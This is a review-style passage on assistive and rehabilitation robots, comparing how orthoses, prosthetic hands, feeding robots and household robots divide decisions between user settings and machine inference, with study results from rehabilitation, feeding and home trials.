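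In a second experiment, the same people moved a cup before and after tiring their arms by lifting weights. Their estimated capability fell from about 46 to 37 N·m and the robot helped slightly more, but neither change was significant. Half of 37 N·m is about 18 N·m, probably more than it takes to lift a cup, which may explain why the robot added so little help. A patient with only a few newton-metres of strength would test the rule properly, but Li and colleagues have not yet tried it with patients.

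### When the patient wants the movement done

Outside rehabilitation, an assistive robot has usually done well if it completes a task quickly with little effort from its user. In Javdani and colleagues' grasping study, letting the robot do most of the work was a good way to pick up a canteen. A stroke patient who let the robot do most of the work in therapy would get the cup to their mouth but miss the practice.

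A patient may want to recover the use of an arm but, after twenty repetitions, also want the robot to take over. A robot that learned only from the patient's behaviour in the session would learn to take over. Someone who is in pain or wants to stop should still be able to stop, whatever the exercise plan says. But a gradual drop in effort is different from a request to stop, and a therapy robot shouldn't treat it as an instruction to do more of the work.

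Usually the patient and therapist agree on a long-term goal, such as drinking without help, and the therapist chooses exercises that lead towards it. The robot then has to infer how the patient is trying to do an exercise, not whether they would rather skip it. In the experiments described here, the researchers chose the targets themselves, and Li and colleagues used κ = 0.5 for everyone.

The setting κ deserves more attention than it gets, because it determines how the robot balances the patient's effort against completing the movement. With a capability of 8 N·m and a movement that needs 10 N·m, the robot adds 6 N·m at κ = 0.5 but only 2.8 N·m at κ = 0.9. A therapist could raise κ as the patient improves and lower it on a bad day. The patient could also help set it, and could use a much lower value at dinner, when the goal is to eat. Costanzi and colleagues note that the same machine can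 serve for both rehabilitation and everyday assistance. It therefore needs some way to distinguish the two uses, and a switch would probably do this better than inference.

Clinical robots already offer different modes. A patient who cannot move at all may need the robot to repeat a fixed path. As movement returns, a more compliant controller lets the patient deviate from the path and make corrections. Harmony, the exoskeleton in the brain-control experiments, can also make a movement harder by resisting it.

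Making the robot wait for an attempt is another way to keep the patient involved. Mitra and colleagues argue that robot therapy has had only modest effects partly because most robots move the limb without directly engaging the damaged brain circuits. They cite evidence that the nervous system adapts better when the feeling of movement follows the patient's own intention. But a trigger only guarantees effort at the start. The exoskeleton can then move the arm without further effort from the patient, which is why their separate stop signal may be useful. Like the other control experiments here, their study measured control rather than recovery, so it remains unclear whether better intention detection leads to better therapy.

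### Hands that choose their own grip

A prosthetic hand raises no such conflict, because its wearer wants the object held. But the hand is hard to control because it has many joints and the wearer has few signals to move them. Some prostheses therefore use a camera to choose the type of grip, its width and the angle of the hand, and a muscle signal to control when the hand closes or opens.

Zaman, Shi and Jiang (2025), in *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures*, started with a prosthetic hand that needs no muscle signals. A neural network, trained on recordings of people operating the hand remotely, uses images from a wrist camera to control when the hand grasps and lets go. Letting go is the weak point because such systems usually treat an object close to a table as ready to be put down, which fails when the wearer wants to hand a bottle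 to someone or hold it just above the table.

Zaman and colleagues used a motion sensor to let the wearer decide when the hand opens or closes. They compared three gestures as signals: shrugging the shoulder, flapping the elbow and shaking the wrist. The program detects a burst of sharp back-and-forth movement that stands out from the movement of the last few seconds. The same gesture switches the hand between open and closed.

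Fourteen able-bodied people and a 61-year-old man born with underdeveloped hands tried the gestures on a ball, a box and a mustard bottle. The elbow flap and the shrug each worked about 95% of the time, and the wrist shake 88%. Ten of the 15 participants preferred the elbow flap. Only one preferred the shrug, which participants found tiring and unnatural, so accuracy alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a gesture. The man with the limb difference preferred a fourth gesture, turning his forearm, because it was quick and small.

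Twelve of the participants then compared three ways of dividing the work. In autonomous mode, the hand grasped and let go by itself. In hybrid mode, it grasped by itself but waited for an elbow flap to let go. In manual mode, it waited for an elbow flap before either action.

| Measure | Autonomous | Hybrid | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | 93.3% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| Successful releases | 77.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
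| Feeling of control (out of 5) | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.17 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Preferred for daily use (ties split) | 4.5 people | 4.5 people | 3 people |

Releases were significantly more reliable when the wearer triggered them, while the grasp was about as good in every mode. It therefore seems sensible to let the camera control the grasp and the wearer control the release. Yet as many people chose the autonomous hand as the hybrid one, even though the autonomous hand failed on more than a fifth of releases. It was probably the fastest, taking an estimated 2 to 3 seconds to grasp and release, compared with 5 to 6 in manual mode. Zaman and colleagues also suspect that the novelty of a hand that moves by itself made it more attractive. People who had to live with the hand might be less forgiving than people testing it in a laboratory, where dropping a mustard bottle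 does little harm.

The man with the limb difference was most comfortable in manual mode because it was predictable, but said he would want the autonomous mode for daily use if it became more reliable. He also informally tried a version in which the hand acted by itself and a gesture immediately reversed whatever it was doing, and he preferred it to the other three. One person's opinion is weak evidence, but the design is appealing because the user has to make an effort only when the hand is wrong. It would still need testing in everyday life, where putting on a coat might be mistaken for an elbow flap.

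### Tests with the people who would wear them

Gantenbein and colleagues included only studies in which people wore the orthosis and controlled it in real time, so their figures leave out much earlier-stage work. Even so, the average study had about five participants, two of them from the group the device was meant for. Only 40.9% of the studies clearly included anyone from that group. Almost half tested only people outside it, and the rest didn't give enough information to tell. Four years later, Costanzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in muscle-controlled exoskeletons, with most experiments on healthy people and many on the elbow alone.

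The studies also measured little that would matter at home. Gantenbein and colleagues checked them for 12 aspects of usability, such as reliability, mental effort and comfort. The average study assessed 1.5 of these for its method of detecting intention, and a third assessed none. Only two studies assessed comfort and seven assessed ease of setup, although a review of what stroke survivors need from such devices lists both as important. A person with one working hand may well abandon an orthosis that takes ten minutes to put on, even if it detects their muscle signals accurately.

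There is also no agreed level of accuracy that would be good enough. Gantenbein and colleagues cite the hot coffee problem, a thought experiment in which a device that is right 99% of the time still spills hot coffee on its wearer once in every hundred attempts. By that standard, none of the accuracy figures in this section would be acceptable for drinking coffee, though many would be for picking up a sponge. The acceptable error rate depends on the task and the person, so Gantenbein and colleagues suggest that researchers set it with the intended users.

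They also recommend giving wearers several ways to control the same device. Someone might use their voice at home and a button at the cinema. Buttons rarely get much research attention, perhaps because they are so simple, but they are reliable, need almost no training and leave no doubt about what the wearer wants. Their main drawback is that they usually require a free hand, which a person who needs an arm orthosis may not have.

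## Feeding robots: which bite, when and how

A button works well for giving one instruction, but a meal requires many. For each bite, a feeding robot has to choose a piece of food, pick it up, decide when to approach, bring the food to the mouth and move away. A user who directed all five steps would give 150 instructions in a meal of thirty bites. If the robot made every decision, the user would have no say in the meal. Designers therefore divide the decisions between the user and the robot.

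| Decision | What the user can state | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Which food | A name, a point on a picture, or an order for the whole meal | The next bite, from the plate and earlier bites |
| How to pick it up | The angle of the fork | A suitable movement, from a camera image |
| When to approach | A button press or spoken command | Readiness, from an open mouth, chewing, talking or head movement |
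| How to deliver it | Inside or outside the mouth, distance, speed | The position of the face and a suitable angle |
| When to move away | A button press or a nod | That the bite is gone, from a camera or the force on the fork |

In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, the robot inferred from joystick movements which of three bites a person wanted. Naming the food or tapping it in a picture takes much less effort, so recent systems usually let the user choose the bite directly. Timing is harder to leave to the user, because the right moment can pass before they press the button.

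### No clear preference for more autonomy

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested how much of the work of feeding each bite people want the robot to handle. In a laboratory, a JACO arm fed pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe to ten people with mobility impairments, eight men and two women aged 28 to 57.

With full autonomy, the user chose only the fruit. The robot decided how to spear it, approached when its camera detected an open mouth, and chose the angle of delivery. The researchers used the open mouth as a cue because caregivers said they look for it. With low autonomy, the user also chose a vertical or tilted fork, selected one of two delivery angles, and told the robot when to approach. Three partial versions each automated just one of these decisions.

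Participants tried full autonomy in a first study, which compared speeds and interfaces. In a second study, they compared low autonomy with the partial versions. Each partial version ran once normally and once with a deliberate error, such as a five-second delay after the participant opened their mouth. The robot always recovered after one failed attempt.

The second study found no significant differences between the levels of autonomy. Participants thought low autonomy took more effort than the full autonomy they had tried earlier, but partial autonomy didn't seem to reduce the effort. This may be because most of the effort lies in following the sequence, and automating one decision still leaves the user waiting for the next prompt. One participant disliked "having it do step by step" and wanted to give a single command.

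Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot. Their average ratings for whether they would use each version, out of 5, also showed no significant differences:

| Version | Without error | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 4.00 | Not tested |
| Robot decides how to pick up the food | 3.57 | 3.43 |
| Robot decides when to approach | 4.14 | 3.86 |
| Robot decides how to deliver the food | 4.00 | 3.57 |

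The ten people in the laboratory said they would accept errors about 30% of the time in picking up food and about 25% of the time in delivering it. One said the robot's limitations wouldn't stop him using it, because it "totally beats going hungry". None of them noticed the five-second delay.

Autonomy may still make a difference, since ten people are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The six participants with the most severe limitations also gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four (p < 0.03), which the overall average doesn't show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had tuned the robot so that either fork angle would work, so users never made a bad choice with low autonomy. This probably made low autonomy look better than it would at home.

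The clearest result was that participants rated voice control above a web page on most questions when they ate alone (p < 0.001), but rated the web page higher on most questions when they ate with their caregivers (p < 0.05). Voice commands started with "Alexa, ask the robot to", which is awkward in the middle of a conversation. However, one person found the web page too distracting in company, and another liked telling the robot what he wanted and carrying on talking.

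### When to offer the next bite

An open mouth is an ambiguous signal for a bite at a shared table, because people also open their mouths to talk. The user may have to stop talking and face the camera for every bite. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) presents a system that predicts the right moment for a bite during group meals, using three cameras and a set of microphones in the middle of the table. According to Padmanabha and colleagues, the system needed two companions at the table and was not significantly better than the open-mouth method on most measures.

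Their own system, WAFFLE, puts the sensors on the user. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses picks up chewing and head movements. A microphone against the throat picks up swallowing and speech but not other sounds in the room. Twice a second, a program summarises the latest second of data in 48 numbers, and a small neural network uses them to predict how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot then follows a simple rule:

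move if the predicted time ≤ τ, otherwise stop

The user sets the threshold τ between 4 and 8 seconds, and a higher value makes the robot more assertive. With τ = 6, the robot moves the fork forward when the prediction is 4 seconds. If the user starts talking and the prediction rises to 8, the robot stops the fork partway.

The training data came from 14 people without impairments, whom the researchers strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. Six of them moved the robot with a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly controlled it and watched for cues such as chewing and glances at the robot.

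The predictions are not very accurate. They were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. With τ = 6, the robot's decisions to move or stop matched those in the recordings 67% of the time. A robot that always moved would have matched 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have matched about 60%. But several moments may suit the user equally well, and a robot that can stop and start again rarely does much harm by moving too early.

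The 15 volunteers in the main test, who also had no impairments, compared WAFFLE with a method that offered a bite every 45 seconds and one that waited for an open mouth and then completed the whole movement. When people ate alone, all 15 found the timing of both WAFFLE and the open-mouth method appropriate, but 13 said WAFFLE's timing was exactly right, while 9 said this of the open-mouth method and none of the fixed interval. WAFFLE also took significantly less physical effort than the open-mouth method and gave a similar feeling of control.

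WAFFLE's advantage was smaller when people ate in company. Equal numbers of people found WAFFLE and the fixed interval appropriate, and 11 found the open-mouth method appropriate. Still, WAFFLE interfered significantly less with conversation than the open-mouth method, and people felt more in control with it than with the fixed interval. Thirteen of the 15 ranked WAFFLE first when eating alone, and ten did when eating in company. Each person had only three bites per method in each setting. The comparison with the open-mouth method is more useful than the one with the fixed interval, because 45 seconds was clearly too slow for people eating alone.

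The volunteers opened their mouths as the fork came close, and this movement made the robot stop. For the home test, Padmanabha and colleagues therefore made the robot finish its approach once it was within 5 centimetres. The man with a spinal cord injury chose the least assertive setting, and the woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive. Both liked the timing, but they tried only WAFFLE, for six bites alone and six in company, so their results don't show whether it is better for them than a button.

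### Whole meals outside the laboratory

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a feeding robot over complete meals. Five people with motor impairments each ate a meal of their choice in an office or conference room. A 43-year-old man with quadriplegia, who had helped design the system as a "community researcher", ate in a cafeteria.

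The user taps a piece of food on a live picture, and an image model draws three possible outlines around it. The user picks one, and the robot chooses among seven ways of moving the fork. The robot doesn't have to recognise the food, so it could handle tofu, brownies and Brussels sprouts.

The robot picked up food on 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person, and delivered nearly every bite. A typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Users generally felt more independent and more in control than with a caregiver. Their usability scores ranged from an F to an A+, and the F came from a man who already had another way to feed himself.

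Across the six meals, users resolved 47 problems themselves through the web page, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move a plate or restart the software. Almost half of those 47 problems came from one man, whose phone kept showing full-screen pop-ups.

The community researcher then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days, sometimes in bed and sometimes in his wheelchair. Lighting caused much of the trouble. Reflections on his forehead interfered with the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on him. At other times he didn't trust the robot near his eyes and steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many small movements until he changed the arm's resting position so that he only had to turn a single joint, which he could do with one button.

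Damage to the camera's mount also made the fork land off-centre, and food rolled away. He sometimes let the robot move above the food, paused it, and steered it the rest of the way himself. The robot delivered at least 80% of bites by itself in six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself in five.

He enjoyed using it at dinner and while watching television, but he couldn't work while eating, because he couldn't dictate text while chewing or read while watching the robot. His caregivers said they would have to feed him themselves when he was in a hurry, because setting up the robot took too long. He could recover from many faults during a meal, but the trial doesn't show that the household could run the robot without the researchers, who set it up and cut up the food for every meal.

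### Changing the robot's program in ordinary language

The home user in Nanavati and colleagues' study changed settings through menus. With FEAST, a feeding robot that also gives drinks and wipes the user's mouth, the user can say or type what should change. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) began their work on FEAST by showing videos of possible situations to 21 people who need help with eating. They made 46 kinds of request and often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to be as fast as possible, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose bites during social meals, while another said that pressing a switch and then waiting would feel like losing control.

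FEAST's program is a behaviour tree, a branching set of steps and checks with adjustable settings. For picking up a bite, the settings include a low, medium or high speed and a wait of 5 to 100 seconds before the robot continues by itself. A large language model turns the user's requests into specific changes, and ordinary software then checks that each new value is within its permitted range. The model can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from positions the researchers have tested. If the changes pass, the robot adopts them and the model writes a short summary for the user.

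Jenamani and colleagues judged that FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 kinds of request, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' system. An occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST made up ten situations, adapted the robot to each, and preferred the adapted version every time. This suggests that newcomers can use the method.

The five-day home trial involved the same two people who later tried WAFFLE. Both were co-authors and had worked on FEAST for about two years. After a practice meal, each ate one meal without distractions, one in front of the television and one with a companion. The robot picked up an average of 89% of bites and delivered 93%. Researchers intervened 18 times and answered 20 questions.

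The language model sometimes misinterpreted a request. The woman asked to use a button to end each drink, but the model applied the button to eating and face-wiping too. The safety check didn't catch this because it tests whether a change is permitted, not whether the user wanted it. She found the mistake by asking the robot about its settings, and fixed it with a more detailed request. A language model also writes the robot's answers, so the answer she got could have been wrong too.

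Other faults came from the robot's inferences. When she leaned forward to drink, the robot mistook the movement for the nod that meant she had finished and took the cup away, so she switched to a button. When the robot failed to detect that a bite was still on the fork, it went back to the plate for another. Users got around this by telling it to spear an empty part of the plate and then offer the same bite again.

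### Learning preferences without breaking safety rules

FEAST users have to ask for each change. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) instead has the robot learn preferences from feedback and apply them to new meals. The robot treats each meal as a constraint satisfaction problem, a set of choices that must together meet a set of conditions. The choices include where to put the plate, how to hold the arm, which sauce to use and how the user signals readiness. The fixed conditions include that the arm can reach the plate and won't hit anything.

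Usually many plans meet these conditions. Suppose the plate could go in 20 positions, and the arm can safely reach it in eight. If the user dislikes having their view blocked, and the arm would block it in five of the eight, the robot chooses from the other three. Learned preferences can only remove options from the safe set, so they can never make an unsafe plan acceptable. If no options remain, the robot uses a default behaviour.

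Each preference is a condition with an adjustable part. The robot scores from 0 to 1 how much its arm would block the user's view, asks the user whether particular positions are a problem, and adjusts the highest score it allows. For sauces, a language model summarises the user's past answers and checks whether a sauce fits them.

The robot can also choose plans that teach it more about the user:

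maximise the average entropy of the preference conditions, subject to all the fixed conditions

If the robot estimates a 90% chance that the user will accept one plate position and a 50% chance for another, the entropies are 0.47 and 1 bit. It tries the second position because it will learn more from the user's answer. The user may therefore occasionally get an annoying arrangement, but not one that breaks a fixed condition.

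In a web study, 60 people planned five imaginary meals with different foods, tables and company. For each meal, they compared the method's choices with those of a version that never learned, without knowing which was which. They then gave their ideal choices and judged pictures of the view from their seat. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the personalised choices (p < 0.005). This is a fairly easy test, since participants told the program directly what they wanted and never ate a meal using its choices. One person then had the fifth meal with a real robot. When a drink arrived, the robot moved both the plate and the drink to keep the view clear, although it had learned that preference only from feeding.

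The guarantee depends on how well the designers write the conditions, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. Strict conditions also suit a wish like "don't block my view" better than one like "go as fast as you safely can", which requires the robot to rank the safe plans rather than rule some out.

### A robot at a shared table

Eating out adds other people's needs and expectations. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), six people with disabilities used an image generator to picture a restaurant meal with a robot. They chose scenes such as a family dinner, a business meal or brunch with friends. One participant often takes her food home when she goes out with friends, rather than eat in front of them.

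They wanted several ways to give commands, because their abilities change with fatigue. One would press buttons on a good day but want more help when her hand was sore. They wanted the robot to communicate very little, perhaps with a beep, or a light to warn that it was about to move. They also wanted it to do more than feed them, such as hold a menu, pass a shared dish, raise a glass for a toast or take out a payment card.

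Participants wanted the robot to anticipate some needs, such as help with paying at the end of a meal, but they expected to stay in charge. For example, the robot could lift the glass, but only when the user decided to make a toast. Some wanted it to respond to visible signs of tiredness, but one participant said it shouldn't know about people's disabilities. Participants also disagreed about whether it should have a personality or talk to other guests, so a single default would not suit everyone.

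Kashyap and colleagues' participants were describing what they wanted from an imagined robot, and they might change their minds after a real meal with one. But their wish for quiet communication is well supported, because both people who used FEAST at home turned off its voice when they had company.

### What to set and what to infer

Settings work best for preferences that stay the same over many bites and are easy to put into words. A person who needs food placed inside the mouth can say so once, which spares them the several unpleasant mistakes a robot would make while learning this from failed bites. With a setting, the user also knows what has changed and can change it back.

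Inference works better for things that change within seconds. People can't keep telling a robot that they are still chewing, especially if they control it by voice. At her social meal, the woman in the FEAST trial had set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, but that was too short, and she kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. She planned to set a longer time, but no fixed delay can suit every conversation. A system like WAFFLE would wait for her to stop talking.

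Users can often adjust how a robot interprets their signals, which makes its inferences more reliable. WAFFLE infers when the user is ready, but the user decides how assertively it acts on that inference. The man in the FEAST trial found that talking could trigger the usual open-mouth signal, so he created one that required him to keep his mouth open for longer.

Adjusting settings also takes work, and the user has to know what to ask for. The man who used Nanavati and colleagues' robot at home liked adjusting its positions, but when the researchers discussed having him describe nearby obstacles to the robot, he said, "Totally automate that." The woman in the FEAST trial suggested describing her surroundings and letting the robot propose a full set of settings for her to correct. Silver and colleagues' method could supply such a proposal after a few meals. Inferred timing may also need setup,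 since someone with unusual chewing or head movements might have to adjust WAFFLE or choose a button instead.

None of these studies compared whole meals eaten by the same disabled users with settings they chose and with timing the robot inferred, so it is still unknown how much setup people would accept in exchange for control.

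## Household robots: unclear requests and personal preferences

A feeding robot can assume that its user wants to eat, but a household robot gets many kinds of requests, and most of them leave a lot out. Someone who says "make me a sandwich" has stated a goal but not which ingredients they want, where to put the sandwich, how fast the robot should move, how far from them it should stop, or whether it should announce what it is doing. If each of these five choices has only three options, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to carry out the request.

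The robot can learn lasting preferences once and apply them to later requests. This is more practical than asking about each choice, because five questions per sandwich would annoy most people and most of the answers would be the same the next day.

### Choosing between two options

A robot can learn preferences by showing the user two ways of doing something and asking which one they like better. The standard model gives each option a score and assumes that people usually, though not always, choose the option with the higher score:

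P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic formula, which Bradley and Terry applied to paired comparisons in 1952. It is the exponential user model with two options instead of many paths. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a score lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%.

The robot estimates the scores from the user's choices. Suppose a user picks a slow approach over a fast one in 8 of 10 comparisons. The best estimate is that slow scores ln(8 ÷ 2) = 1.39 higher than fast. If the user also picks a medium speed over the slow one in 6 of 10 comparisons, medium scores ln(6 ÷ 4) = 0.41 higher than slow. Adding these differences puts medium 1.79 above fast, so the robot can predict that the user would choose medium over fast 86% of the time, without asking about that pair.

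This shortcut fails when a person's preference about one feature depends on another. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. A model that scores speed and silence separately and adds the scores would rank that combination first. The robot can avoid such mistakes by treating every pair of combinations as a separate question, but the number of questions grows quickly. Three levels each of speed, distance and announcements make 27 combinations and 351 pairs.

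### Saying it in ordinary words

The study, from April 2026, tested whether people with paralysis could say what they thought of the robot instead. The ten adult participants had an average age of 45 and conditions such as spinal cord injury, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. They watched videos of a Stretch robot fetching things in a kitchen for a person in a wheelchair. A researcher operated the arm, while the robot drove and spoke by itself, but participants believed that the robot was running a recorded program.

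Each participant gave their preferences about speed, announcements and distance in three ways, in varying order, and rated the workload of each.

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Comparisons | Chose between pairs, up to 153 in all | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 pairs |
| Own words | Commented on each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |

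Comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. Participants rated commenting as less work than the comparisons on every part of the workload scale. The researchers call the difference significant but report no test statistics. The comparisons also covered every pair, which is the most tiring way to run them, and the researchers did not test a method that picks only the most informative pairs. Commenting had less of an advantage over the questionnaire, which was two minutes faster and only somewhat more demanding mentally and physically. However, someone has to write new questions for every new thing the robot can do.

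A language model then sorted the comments using a framework from occupational therapy, which separates, for example, a need for more room around a wheelchair from a feeling of being unsafe. The model then turned the sorted comments into rules. Under a typical rule, the robot keeps a medium distance by default and a larger one when it approaches from the user's side. The program produced ten sets of rules for each person, and a different language model picked the set with the fewest structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere. This check did not test whether the rules matched what the person meant, so the researchers asked the participants, who mostly agreed that the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists, who judged the rules safe and faithful to the comments.

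No robot has yet followed these rules in front of the people who inspired them. The hidden operator also made the arm look more capable than it was, and people might have asked it to keep further away if they had just seen it drop a plate.

### When the task itself is unclear

"Help me with the laundry" is less clear than "Make me a sandwich" because it doesn't name a result. It could mean fetching the detergent, picking up a sock or emptying the dryer. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) chooses between such tasks based on what the user normally does alone and what they ask the robot to do.

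A vision-language model watches the user through the robot's camera and rates each task on 15 demands, including strength, bending, reaching overhead and memory. The robot labels tasks the user did alone as 0 and tasks they requested as 1. It then fits a logistic formula to the past seven days of examples, which gives the probability that this user would want help with a task that makes particular demands. When an unclear request arrives, a larger model proposes up to ten tasks and scores how relevant each one is to the scene and to the user's recent activities. The robot ranks them by

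overall score = relevance × probability that the user wants help

Suppose fetching the detergent has a relevance of 0.9 and picking up a sock 0.7. For someone who lifts things easily but always asks for help with bending, the probabilities of wanting help might be 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying relevance by probability gives 0.18 for the detergent and 0.63 for the sock, so the sock ranks higher even though the detergent is more relevant to starting a wash. The robot offers its best suggestions, and the user makes the final choice.

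Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on videos of three scripted scenarios, running each ten times. In each scenario, the user made eight clear requests that followed a common pattern, then asked for help with the laundry. A suggestion counted as suitable if it fitted the pattern and helped to start the washing machine.

| Earlier requests involved | Most frequent suggestion | Runs with a suitable task in the top two |
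|---|---|---|
| Reaching high | Take a garment off the top of the dryer | 9 of 10 |
| Bending down | Pick up a sock from the floor | 10 of 10 |
| Lifting heavy things | Fetch the detergent from a stool | 10 of 10 |

Without the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions fitted the pattern in 7 of the 10 reaching runs and 6 of the 10 lifting runs, so the score clearly improves the suggestions. But the system took about a minute to respond. Reducing the larger model's reasoning cut this to between 20 and 24 seconds, and successful lifting runs fell from 10 to 7.

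Aliasghari and Nejat wrote the patterns into the scenarios and left tests with real users to future work. Real behaviour is harder to interpret. Someone may bend down without help because their physiotherapist told them to, or because the robot takes too long. A person who never asks for help with a task may also have given it up.

### Remembering from one conversation to the next

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps a written profile of each user. When the user makes a request, a planning program reads the profile, splits the request into steps and sends each step to a vision-language-action model that moves the robot's arm. If the profile lists the user as vegetarian, the program turns "make me a sandwich" into a plan for lettuce between two slices of toast.

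The difficult part is deciding what to store. The program stores a statement in the user's profile only if it should still be true in later conversations. For example, it stores "always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not "I don't want meat today." If a user says that he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five today, the program stores only the fact about the charger. It replaces a preference when the user changes it and deletes it when the user withdraws it.

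In the sandwich test, a real robot worked with toast, lettuce and ham in four layouts. The planner sent 24 steps to the arm in each condition. All 24 were correct when the request specified the sandwich, and also when the user had stated the preference in an earlier conversation and the researchers had since restarted the program. After the user changed their diet, 20 were correct.

These figures count planned steps, and the last one is probably higher than the share of whole sandwiches the system would get right. A ham and lettuce sandwich takes four steps. If each step has a 20 in 24 chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole sandwich comes out right only about 48% of the time. That percentage would be higher if errors cluster in a few sandwiches, as they may well do. The system remembered preferences more reliably than it updated them, and a mistake in an update matters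 more if the change was an allergy.

### Teaching a robot about belongings

A camera can be used to recognise a cup, but its images don't show that the cup belonged to the user's late mother and that nobody drinks from it. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lets people teach a robot who owns an object, what they use it for and where they keep it. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When they handle an object, the system lists what the robot would need to know to help with it later, removes what it has already learned, and scores each remaining gap from 0 to 2 on both relevance to the current activity and usefulness. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the gap with the highest result. For example, it might ask someone drinking from a cup, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

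Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 put away everyday objects in a simulated home. In one round they decided what to teach the robot, in another the robot asked questions after the task, and in another it asked during the task. They rated several kinds of burden on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Burden | User decides | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
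| Having to recall what they did with an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

The overall workload was about the same in all three rounds, so the timing of questions mostly changed the kind of effort. The differences in interruption were not significant overall. Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to decide for themselves. Participants had to imagine that the objects were theirs, and Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot learned the right things. One participant complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" did not show what the robot had stored. If the robot repeated the fact back, the user could catch a mistake before the robot put the wrong cup in the dishwasher.

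### What a push of the joystick should mean

People also differ in how they expect the controls to work. If the robot is holding a fork above a piece of tofu, one person expects a push to the right to stab the tofu, and another expects it to cut the tofu. Ordinary control modes do neither, because each push moves the robot's hand along a fixed axis whatever the task.

Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, replaced the modes with controls learned from examples. A caregiver moves the arm through tasks such as reaching, cutting and scooping. One neural network then squeezes each seven-joint movement into two numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the movement from those numbers and the current situation. Training minimises

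(recorded movement − rebuilt movement)² + λ × irregularity

where the irregularity penalty keeps a slight push from causing a sudden large movement, and λ sets how much it counts. After training, the joystick supplies the two numbers. In a pouring task, one axis might move the cup across the table while the other tilts it.

The decoder has to take the situation into account, because two numbers cannot describe every movement the arm might need to make. In a simulation, a five-jointed arm controlled by a single axis traced a wave. Decoders that used the arm's position had 1% to 4% of the error of a simple linear method, while those that did not use it were barely better than the linear method.

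To fit the controls to one person, the robot makes some example movements and asks which push of the stick should produce each. Another network learns to translate that person's pushes into the decoder's two numbers. Asking about every movement in every position would take too long, so Losey and colleagues build in three expectations that most people share. A push half as hard should move the robot's hand half as far, the opposite push should undo the movement, and the same push should do similar things in nearby positions. If a user says a full push down should lower the fork by 2 centimetres, the robot can assume that half a push lowers it by 1 and a full push up raises it by 2.

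They also combined the learned controls with shared autonomy, which pulls the robot's hand towards likely goals. To stop this pull from holding users to a goal after they change their mind, they trained the decoder so that users could always push the hand at least some way towards any goal.

In four studies, people without disabilities reached for marshmallows, made a simplified apple pie, cut tofu and assembled a dessert. The learned controls improved both their performance and their opinion of the system. Two disabled adults then cut tofu and made a marshmallow dessert, and they were faster and more accurate with the learned controls than with modes. This is encouraging because they had five years of combined experience with robot arms, normally using modes, and so had more practice with the old method. However, two people is a very small sample. The robot needed at most twenty minutes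 of demonstrations for these tasks, but the learned controls cover only the kinds of movement demonstrated. A user who wanted to open a cupboard would have to go back to modes or ask someone to record new demonstrations.

### Robots in two homes

Henry, the man with quadriplegia who steered a robot with his head, used it at home for seven days in the *Independence in the Home* trial. He commanded nearly everything directly. The researchers also tried a form of shared control in which the robot supplied part of the movement, but Henry still decided what to do, in what order and how close the robot should come. The robot had little need to learn his preferences because he expressed them as he steered.

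A robot in New Hampshire prompts its user instead of waiting for requests. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, describes a Stretch 4 in the home of Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair. Several times a day the robot, which they call Robbie, rolls out and prompts Brian to eat, drink, take medicine or exercise. It asks questions such as "Do you want to exercise now?", and he answers yes or no. Nobody steers it, but a program set up in advance for Brian determines what it offers, and the couple keep a copy on the wall. The robot mainly infers where he is. For example, it reminds him to wash only after he enters the bathroom.

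Brian said the robot "just really kind of set me free almost", and Brenda can now leave him at home while she buys groceries. This is one couple's account in a news story, and it doesn't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the attention they get from a university laboratory. But it suggests that a robot can be very useful while inferring almost nothing about its user's wishes.

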